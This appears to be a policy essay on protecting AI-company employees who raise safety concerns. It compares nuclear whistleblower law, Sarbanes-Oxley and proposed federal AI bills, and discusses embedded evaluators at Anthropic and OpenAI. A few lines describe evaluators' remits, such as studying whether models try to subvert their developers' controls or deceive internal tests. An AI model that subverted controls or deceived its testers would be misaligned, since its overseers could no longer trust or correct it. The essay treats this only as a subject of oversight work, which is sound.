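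Courts offer some protection, but it is slow and uneven. Anthropic sued over the government's measures, and a federal judge in California blocked them in March 2026, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.

An agency might also want a supplier's employee silenced, as the rebuke to the expert at Hanford suggests. Both contractor statutes partly address this by barring a company from punishing a whistleblower at a federal official's request, unless the official has authority to order the punishment and the order leaves the company no choice.

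Having the inspector general decide whether there was a breach would help, but inspectors general are not fully independent. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A supplier that thought a finding was a pretext could still sue for the withheld money, and the agency would then have to defend the finding in court.

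## What can the Labor Department do for an AI employee who is punished?

At the moment, the Labor Department can usually do nothing. It can order a nuclear employer to rehire a worker it punished for raising a safety concern, and to pay her lost wages, damages and legal costs, but no statute gives it the same power over AI developers. It can help an AI employee only if some other law covers her. The most useful candidate, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, protects reports of fraud at listed companies, not warnings about dangerous models.

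Bills in Congress would give AI employees a complaint process much like the one for nuclear workers. This process can compensate a worker well if she wins, but it is slow, most complainants don't win, and the department can't fine the employer.

### How a nuclear worker's complaint proceeds

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 protects people who work for reactor owners, those owners' contractors and some Energy Department contractors. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates such cases. Until 1992 the limit was 30 days.

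OSHA tells the employer and the NRC about the complaint, then checks whether it is plausible. The worker has to show that her protected activity may have been a "contributing factor" in the punishment, meaning one of the reasons, not necessarily the main one. Timing is often enough at this stage. Dana lost her job the same month she reported the skipped test, so OSHA would probably open an investigation unless her employer could show straight away that it would have fired her anyway.

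To win, she must prove that the report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. As under the NRC's rule, the employer can still prevail if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a Sarbanes-Oxley case involving the same test, that a worker need not prove that her employer meant to retaliate. This helps when a manager sincerely found an engineer difficult to work with because she kept raising safety concerns.

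The process is supposed to be fast. OSHA has 30 days to investigate, and the department has 90 days from the complaint to issue an order. Either side then has 30 days to ask for a hearing before one of the department's administrative law judges, who looks at the evidence afresh. OSHA doesn't normally argue the worker's case at the hearing, so she needs a lawyer. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board and then to a federal appeals court.

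If the employer asks for a hearing, it doesn't have to take the worker back yet. Once a judge has ruled for her, the department can order the employer to reinstate her during the appeal, but she can't collect damages until there is a final decision. If the department hasn't reached a final decision within a year, and she isn't to blame for the delay, she can start again in federal district court, as Walter Tamosaitis did over his removal from the Hanford project.

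### One agency compensates and the other punishes

A nuclear worker who loses her job in retaliation has to ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and the NRC for a fine against her employer, because neither agency can order both.

The worker controls the Labor Department case and can settle or drop it, but the NRC controls its own case. For example, the NRC still cited TVA a year after Michael McBrearty settled his Labor Department complaint.

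Section 211 also separates the safety question from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a worker has a complaint pending. If the Labor Department decides that nobody retaliated, the NRC may not treat this as evidence that the hazard doesn't exist. These rules make sense because a worker can be right about a hazard and still have lost her job for some other reason.

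If one agency relies on another's finding, its case can fail when a court reverses that finding. This happened in the 1990s, when the NRC's proposed fine against TVA lost its basis after a court reversed the Labor Department's finding. Two separate investigations avoid this problem but may reach opposite conclusions about the same dismissal.

No federal agency plays the NRC's role for AI. If an AI employee could complain to OSHA and then settled, the settlement would normally end her complaint, and no federal agency would examine what the company had done about the rest of her team.

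### How long cases take and how many people win

OSHA's whistleblower staff enforce more than twenty federal laws, on subjects from trucking to food safety. In 2020 the Labor Department's inspector general counted about 120 positions in the program, slightly fewer than the year before, and found that investigations took 279 days on average, roughly nine times what section 211 allows. Complaints rose sharply during the pandemic, so these figures may not reflect OSHA's pace in 2026, but OSHA had been missing its deadlines for years before the pandemic.

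The investigation is also only the first stage. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, complained that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and lost his job in February 2012. He went to the Labor Department and then to court, where a jury awarded him about $900,000 in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024. In February 2025, the appeals court ordered a new trial on a different ground, leaving Murray without a final judgment thirteen years after he lost his job.

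Few complainants have won a ruling. Law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). OSHA found for the employee in 3.6% of the cases it decided, and administrative law judges did so in 6.5%. GAO reported favorable outcomes for about a fifth of complaints under all of OSHA's whistleblower laws in 2007. Its rate is higher because it counted settlements, which made up nearly all the favorable outcomes.

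Many of the workers in Moberly's numbers lost before anyone considered whether their employer had retaliated, so the numbers don't show that most complaints were baseless. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries, which suggests it thought those workers had something worth reporting.

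Settlements distort the rate as well. An employer facing a strong complaint has good reason to settle early, so the cases that reach a decision are probably weaker than average. OSHA's count of wins also omits workers who take their cases to federal court, even if a jury later finds for them.

Given the low success rate, a lawyer will tell an engineer who asks about her chances that she is unlikely to win a formal decision, that a settlement is the most likely good outcome, and that the case could take years. Her colleagues can find this out too. The early Sarbanes-Oxley cases also suggest that who a law covers can matter more than the size of the award, and the same may be true of the AI bills.

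### Sarbanes-Oxley and the listed AI companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Its whistleblower section applies to companies with publicly traded securities and to their subsidiaries. It covers Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and has covered Anthropic since November 2026, while OpenAI is still private.

As Gitau and colleagues point out, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that the law also protects employees of listed companies' contractors. An OpenAI researcher punished for a safety warning might argue that OpenAI is a contractor of Microsoft, but I doubt this would work. *Lawson* concerned people who managed mutual funds for a listed client with no employees of its own, and lower courts have been reluctant to extend the ruling to every supplier of a large company.

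The bigger obstacle is what the employee reports. Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports about mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, violations of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and other federal offenses involving fraud on shareholders. A report that a model could help someone build a weapon does not in itself allege any of these.

But a safety problem can become part of a securities fraud if the company misleads investors about it. Suppose Dana's employer is publicly traded, and its prospectus states that it runs a particular safety test before every release. Dana finds that the team skipped the test. If she tells her manager only that the model may be dangerous, Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't protect her. If she adds that the prospectus is now false and that investors would care, it probably does, provided her belief is reasonable. The danger is the same in both cases, but an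 engineer who has never read the prospectus wouldn't think to mention it.

This may make Sarbanes-Oxley more useful at AI companies than it first appears, because developers that sell shares have to describe their risks and often describe their safety work. But a company can weaken this protection by promising less, since an employee will find little to contradict in a vague warning that "safeguards may fail."

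An employee has 180 days to complain to OSHA, and can move to federal court if the department hasn't decided within another 180 days. She can win reinstatement, back pay with interest, and her legal costs. The company can't force her into arbitration under an agreement she signed before the dispute.

An employee of a listed developer who takes her concern to the SEC gets stronger rights under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, including double back pay and the right to go directly to court. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited these rights to people who had reported to the SEC before the employer punished them. Someone who went only to her manager, as most people do first, has to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

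### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

In May 2025 Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) with four other senators. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it has a companion in the House, H.R. 3460. It defines employers to include almost any business that pays someone for work, so it would apply to a small start-up as well as to OpenAI. SB 53 covers fewer kinds of workers and employers.

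A worker could report three kinds of problem:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

She only needs to reasonably believe that she has found one of these. She can report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, a member of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with it.

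Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the defining feature of S. 1792 is its protection for reports of danger, since many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. The bill also has a lower threshold than SB 53, which protects warnings of danger only if the risk is catastrophic. Under S. 1792, an engineer who had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was insecure could have warned a federal agency without first working out which statute the company was breaking.

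The bill bans employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a worker for a protected report. The list is broader than the nuclear statute's and would make TVA's successful defense harder to repeat, because an employer that sent an engineer home on full pay would have to explain why that was not a suspension.

S. 1792 would also help in disputes about the real reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, she would have to show that her objections concerned a danger the law covers and were one of the reasons for the decision, and the timing would help her. OpenAI would then need clear and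 convincing evidence that it would have fired her over the alleged discrimination alone. It might have such evidence, but no federal AI law now requires the company to produce it.

### Getting to court, and getting paid

Under S. 1792, a worker first complains to the Labor Department. If the department reaches no final decision within 180 days, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. OSHA's investigations took 279 days on average in 2020, so most workers with a pending complaint could probably go to court before OSHA issued its findings.

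Under the bill, a worker must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and she may have only 90 days to do it. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law, section 42121(b) of Title 49, which sets that limit. The department already applies the 90-day limit under an anti-money-laundering law that borrows the same procedure. Gitau and colleagues count the bill's time limit among its strengths, listing it as six years from the retaliation or three years from when the worker learned the key facts, but in the bill's text those periods apply to the lawsuit. Unless Congress adds a longer period for the complaint, an engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer may lose her claim, while a nuclear worker in the same position would still have two months left.

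A worker who wins must get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal fees. Her employer can't take these rights away in a contract or a severance deal, and can't make her go to arbitration or mediation first.

The size of a double back pay award at an AI company depends heavily on whether the court counts equity as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose Dana earned that much and was out of work for two years. Double back pay would come to about $2.2 million if the court counted her equity, and between about $960,000 and $1.25 million if it counted only cash. Either amount would be smaller if she found other work in the meantime. Courts disagree about unvested shares, so she couldn't know in advance which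 figure to expect.

| | Section 211 (nuclear) | Sarbanes-Oxley | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose staff | Reactor owners, their contractors, some Energy Department contractors | Listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Almost any employer |
| Main subject of a protected report | Nuclear safety | Fraud and securities violations | AI dangers, security lapses, breaches of federal law |
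| Deadline for the complaint | 180 days | 180 days | Probably 90 days |
| Wait before going to court | 1 year | 180 days | 180 days |
| Back pay | Single | Single | Double |
| Can the Labor Department fine the employer? | No | No | No |

### The gaps critics see

Gitau and colleagues work for two nonprofits that support S. 1792 and want Congress to strengthen it. Their main objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which appears in no other federal whistleblower law. A company could argue that any response, however superficial, was appropriate and that the employee therefore has no protection.

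Gitau and colleagues argue that the wording would make the worker prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This seems a little too pessimistic, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes there was such a failure, even if she is wrong. I worry more about the order of events. An engineer who tells her manager about a danger as soon as she finds it is not reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had time to respond. Read literally, the bill might protect her only when she warns a second time. Deleting the words about the response, as Gitau and colleagues recommend, would fix this, and courts have decades of decisions on what counts as a "substantial and specific danger".

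The bill also leaves a gap for outsiders who test models. Staff at an independent evaluation organization may see that a developer reported its results selectively. But the bill protects workers only from someone who pays them, and these staff work for their own organization, which often tests models under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues would extend the protection to anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

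The bill also leaves out reports that a company broke a state AI law, unless the same facts amount to a federal violation or one of the dangers the bill covers. This is a large omission because states currently impose the main safety duties on American developers.

Several of the other proposals address pressures that are unusually strong at AI companies. Many researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job can force them to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues would let such a worker stay and work while her complaint is pending. They would also presume retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, as California already does under some of its labor laws. Finally, they would protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

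The last of these, disclosure to journalists or the public, is the hardest to judge. A researcher who publishes details of a model's weakness may help attackers before the company can fix it. But if the company and the regulator have both ignored her, she may have no one else to tell. Limiting the protection to people who have already tried another channel would reduce the risk, though the exception for imminent danger would apply in the very cases where publishing details could do the most harm.

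Confidentiality agreements can keep employees quiet even when a court would not enforce them. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. S. 1792 would void such a promise to the extent that it blocked a protected report, but a company could still ask people to sign one, and many employees would assume it was binding.

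Gitau and colleagues also want judges to be able to protect a worker's job while the case is pending. The bill may already do part of this. It borrows an aviation procedure that requires OSHA to order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. But OSHA must finish investigating first, and in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce such an order. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a judge directly for this protection, which is likely to be faster.

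### The defense-bill amendment

S. 1792 has been in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions since the Senate sent it there on the day it was introduced, judging by LegisLetter's *S. 1792* and the lack of any later public action. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode AI, wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley.

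In June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried a faster route by offering S. 1792, nearly unchanged, as amendment 6115 to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered them, so the main difference is that the amendment has a better chance of a vote.

That chance has been smaller than usual this year. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, the Senate's text was still its Armed Services Committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).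 On December 3, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun. Negotiators could add the whistleblower text, but there is no public sign that they have.

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. Supporters of S. 1792 would then have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

### The Great American AI Act and state law

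The most ambitious attempt to combine federal protection for AI workers with limits on state law was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft in June 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to Roll Call.

Section 113 of the draft offers employees and independent contractors much the same remedies as S. 1792, including reinstatement and double back pay. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes it as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law", without mentioning dangers that break no law. This may be shorthand, because DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft took its whistleblower provisions from existing bipartisan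 legislation, and S. 1792 defines an "AI violation" to include an inadequate response to danger. If the summary is accurate, though, the draft would drop S. 1792's protection for reports about such dangers, which is the part that matters most to safety researchers.

In exchange, for three years section 121 would have preempted, or overridden, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois but kept laws that apply to everyone, such as consumer protection statutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

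The draft's effect on a California worker would have depended on whether she was a covered employee or a contractor. SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, so the draft would probably have overridden them along with the rest of the law. A covered employee would have lost the anonymous channel with its monthly updates and the chance of an early injunction, but kept the protection of California's general whistleblower law, which applies to every employer. A contractor would have lost nothing, because neither state law protects her, and would have gained the right to seek double back pay. I don't think the draft was plainly worse for workers than existing law, because although it would have removed a narrow law with good internal channels, it would have added a broad one that compensates workers after they are punished.

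The federal protection would also have outlasted the three-year ban on state laws. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, the whistleblower title had no expiry date. Once the ban ended, California could have had both the federal protection and its own law.

That trade is no longer on offer in this form. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill left out the whistleblower title but still overrode state laws, though only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. SB 53's ban on retaliation might have survived that wording, but the sponsors' summary listed SB 53 among the laws the bill would displace, and a developer would no doubt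 have argued that this meant the whole law.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, was a major reason for the bill. It would be odd if a bill prompted in large part by one researcher's warning removed the state law that protects researchers who give warnings from inside AI companies.

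By early December the politics had shifted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, none of which overrides stronger state laws:

- a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor
- the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model
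- a draft SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The third proposal is the only bipartisan one, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three would also have to start again in January.

| Proposal | Protection for AI staff | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
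| S. 1792 | Reports of danger, security lapses and federal violations | None | In committee since May 2025 |
| Defense-bill amendment | Nearly identical | No general override | Offered in June, with no sign of adoption |
| Great American AI Act | At least reports of federal violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft, partly reused in the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | None | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Trahan has since revised it |

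### Could an agency act when nobody complains?

Under S. 1792 and the amendment, the Labor Department could not act until a worker filed a case, and it could not fine the company if she won. Besides the usual remedies, it could order "any other appropriate remedy with respect to the violation". It might use that power to make the company correct the worker's file, post a notice about staff rights or perhaps retrain the managers involved. That would be a small version of what the NRC gets in a confirmatory order. But the department could order these steps only if the worker won her case, and the words "with respect to the violation" would make it hard to demand a survey of the whole company.

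Gitau and colleagues propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $10 billion could owe $100 million, nearly 270 times the NRC's daily maximum per violation. Directors would take a fine that large seriously, but it seems too high for a typical dispute over one dismissal, so the department would need rules for setting lower amounts, like the NRC's severity levels. The proposal also has a constitutional problem, because the department would impose the fine after its own hearing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC could not do this in fraud cases, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Congress could avoid the argument by having the department sue in court.

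The proposed fine would not strictly require a complaint from the worker, so the department could impose it even after she had settled. It would still require an act of retaliation, so the department could not impose it merely because her colleagues had learned to keep quiet.

The Great American AI Act comes closer to solving this, though largely by accident. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. Government-licensed auditors would check whether they complied. If a company's framework promised a yearly staff survey, the auditors could see whether the company had run it, and the government could fine the company if it hadn't, even if nobody had complained. As under SB 53, however, a company could probably avoid this risk by making no promises to staff in its framework.

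Congress could go further by following an existing securities rule. SEC Rule 21F-17 makes it unlawful to impede anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalize a company for the wording of a contract, even if no employee stayed silent because of it. Gitau and colleagues want a similar ban in S. 1792. Such a ban would suit an agency with few investigators, because they could read a developer's standard severance agreement in an afternoon.

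The Labor Department also has some experience investigating employers without a complaint. Its wage inspectors can choose an industry and examine employers' payroll records, partly because underpaid workers are often afraid to come forward. Congress could let the department examine AI developers' handling of safety concerns in the same way. Inspectors could check, for example, how many reports employees filed in a year, how many the company answered, and how many of the people who filed them still work there.

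## Who could check whether AI staff feel able to speak before anyone is punished?

Probably nobody is in a position to check this at the moment. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators into their offices, but only to study AI models. Illinois will soon require yearly audits of large developers, and California will start producing yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, but neither state seems to require anyone to examine whether employees feel able to speak up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does examine this, and most of its methods don't require proof that anyone broke a rule.

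### How the NRC looks for early signs

The NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the operator must give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and must ensure that nobody at the plant announces an inspector's arrival. This lets residents see a lot of ordinary behavior. An inspector who sits in on the same meeting every morning may notice that an engineer has stopped raising objections, long before she would file a complaint.

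Inspectors also ask workers directly. Until the NRC overhauled reactor oversight in 2026, a team normally visited each plant every two years to check how well it found and fixed problems. The team interviewed workers, individually or in small groups, about whether they would hesitate to raise a safety concern and whether they knew of anyone who had suffered for raising one. If the answers were worrying, the agency could send inspectors back to examine only the work environment.

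NRC staff count the allegations from each site and compare the totals with those from earlier years and other plants. They also review operators' surveys of their own staff and the files of employee concerns programs. A good file shows what the worker reported, who looked into it and what answer she got.

### What the signs can miss

Resident inspectors get to know the managers as well as the workers, which is one reason the NRC limits how long they stay at a site. An engineer may also avoid an inspector's office if her colleagues can see her enter it. Interviews depend on people trusting the interviewer to keep their names confidential, and the most frightened workers are the least likely to have that trust. A concerns program's files cover only the people who trusted the program enough to use it.

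Surveys reach more people, but a company-wide average can hide a problem in the team that matters most. Suppose 95% of a company's 1,000 employees say they feel free to raise concerns. If 20 of the 50 who disagree belong to a 30-person safety team, two-thirds of that team don't feel free to raise concerns.

A fall in allegations is the hardest sign to interpret because it may mean fewer problems or more fear. When an Energy Department contractor warned its staff against using the department's concerns program, anyone looking only at the drop in complaints might have thought conditions had improved. Comparing reports to managers with allegations to the NRC helps. If internal reports hold steady while allegations fall, workers have probably come to trust their managers more. If internal reports fall and allegations rise, they have probably lost that trust. If both fall, inspectors have to ask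 workers whether they feel able to speak up.

### METR at Anthropic

The closest thing to a resident inspector at an AI developer is a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Their role would include checking "adherence to safety practices and commitments", according to the pledge as quoted by Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

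The access began the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic has compared the METR employees to resident bank examiners.

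METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists alignment, control (whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them) and the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, but not work climate. Amodei's wording is broader. In 2025 Anthropic committed to give staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy, and an evaluator who checks adherence to commitments could reasonably test whether that channel works. The evaluator could send in a trial report and time the reply without a new agreement, but would need Anthropic's cooperation to interview people about the channel.

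Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories that it defined in advance, and it decides what falls within them. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had happened. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It would be hard to give the same reason for withholding a staff survey, because knowing whether Anthropic's engineers are nervous about speaking up wouldn't help a competitor train a better model.

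Gyges's more basic objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also argues that the two organizations are too close socially for METR to count as independent by an accountant's standards. METR discloses these ties, and it takes no payment for its assessments, which removes one common source of pressure. But Gyges is right about revocation, because no law makes Anthropic keep the evaluators. A nuclear reactor owner, by contrast, would break a federal rule by locking out a resident inspector.

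Such an arrangement could end quietly. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them drop out without the public learning of it. This probably helped persuade cautious companies to take part, but it would be a serious flaw in a check on work climate, because a company with frightened staff would have the most reason to leave. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A rule requiring developers to explain publicly why they removed an evaluator would fit well in that proposal.

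### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The company named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their work with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Alignment, control and the speed-up of AI research | Can require redactions in set categories |
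| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Can request redactions of confidential information and limit use of what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well its internal tests detect deception and similar behavior | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |
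| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Can redact confidential information |

These subjects don't include the treatment of staff, although Apollo Research's own *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had given a good reason to include it. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model. Those norms surely include whether an engineer reports a warning sign in the middle of a training run.

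The rules on talking to employees would make it hard to add the subject later. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who is afraid of her managers will not approach assessors on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

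Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is a sensible precaution when an engineer misremembers how a model behaved, because Apollo can check the logs. But it works badly when employees are afraid to speak, because the main evidence of their fear is what they say in private. OpenAI would in effect have to certify that its own employees were afraid of it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could at least tell readers so.

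The arrangements are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access that Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. The published terms include no rule on who can end the pilot early. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An assessor that hopes to return has some reason to avoid awkward subjects outside its remit.

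Under Transluce's agreement, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. Delaware's attorney general wanted this committee to be able to stop a model's release. If assessors had permission to study work climate, their findings would reach people who could act on them.

Mowshowitz thinks the program deserves some credit, since no one forced OpenAI to do it, but falls well short of what Altman promised. That seems fair, because an assessor that finds a dangerous model does useful work even if it never asks whether staff feel able to speak. If it does find that staff are afraid, though, it has little legal protection for reporting it. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation, even for helping a government investigation.

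### Audits in Illinois and summaries in California

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. An auditor who returns each year could spot changes that a six-week visit would miss. But the auditor would naturally judge the company against its own published safety framework. If that framework contains no commitments to staff, the auditor probably has no duty to look at speak-up channels, which is also a weakness of the audits in the Great American AI Act. Illinois could fix this by requiring auditors to examine the channels and a staff survey.

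California's duty starts sooner, on January 1, 2027. From then, SB 53 requires the attorney general to report each year to the legislature and the governor on the whistleblower reports he has reviewed from covered employees. He must anonymize and aggregate the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or a worker's confidentiality.

Such a report will reveal little about whether staff feel able to speak. It counts only what reached the attorney general, so it leaves out whatever employees sent through the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. If the first edition counts three reports, nobody will know whether three people saw a danger or thirty did. The numbers will also be so small that breaking them down by company could expose the person who came forward, but combining the companies hides which one has a problem.

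The legislature could make the report more useful by requiring each large developer to send the state a few figures from its internal channel, such as how many concerns came in, how many the company answered on time and how many of the people who gave their names when raising concerns still work there. Developers already have to share the concerns with their directors every quarter, so this would add little work. The EU's AI Office could ask signatories of the code of practice for similar figures.

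### What outsiders can learn from a written policy

Some outsiders review only what companies publish, so they don't need access. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, campaigns for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. By early 2026, OpenAI was still the only major developer that had published its full policy, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

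OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) goes beyond banning retaliation and tells managers to "foster an environment where people feel safe and supported in speaking up", which is close to the NRC's definition of a safety-conscious work environment. But AIWI found that the protection from retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, that the company could use legal privilege to keep its investigations out of court, and that it is unclear how separate the investigators are from lawyers, human resources and executives. The last concern seems justified, because the page that introduces the policy lists OpenAI's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams as the ones that handle reports of violations.

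The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scores companies on whether they state clearly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. In its January 2026 index, Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7, and Meta and xAI 0. Scores like these give companies a reason to improve their wording, which is easy to do, and clear wording helps employees understand what they are allowed to report.

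A policy can look good while people are too frightened to use it. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a 24-hour anonymous hotline. At the time, the company was still pressing departing employees to sign the kind of agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and those who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and the practice seems to date back to 2017. A reviewer who checked only for a hotline that spring would have concluded that OpenAI met the requirement.

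### What a credible check would need

Interviews with staff have to be confidential, and the company can't choose who takes part. An evaluator could invite everyone on the teams that work most closely with dangerous models, plus people who have recently left, and meet them away from the office. Interviewers should be free to report in general terms what they hear, without the company attesting to it. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not approve the findings.

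A survey should ask what people did as well as how they feel. For example, an evaluator could ask Dana's forty colleagues each year whether they noticed something unsafe and whether they told anyone.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed something unsafe | 12 | 15 |
| Told someone | 9 | 6 |
| Share who told someone | 75% | 40% |

The survey shows that people noticed more problems and kept more of them to themselves. A manager who saw only that reports had fallen from nine to six might conclude that the work had become safer.

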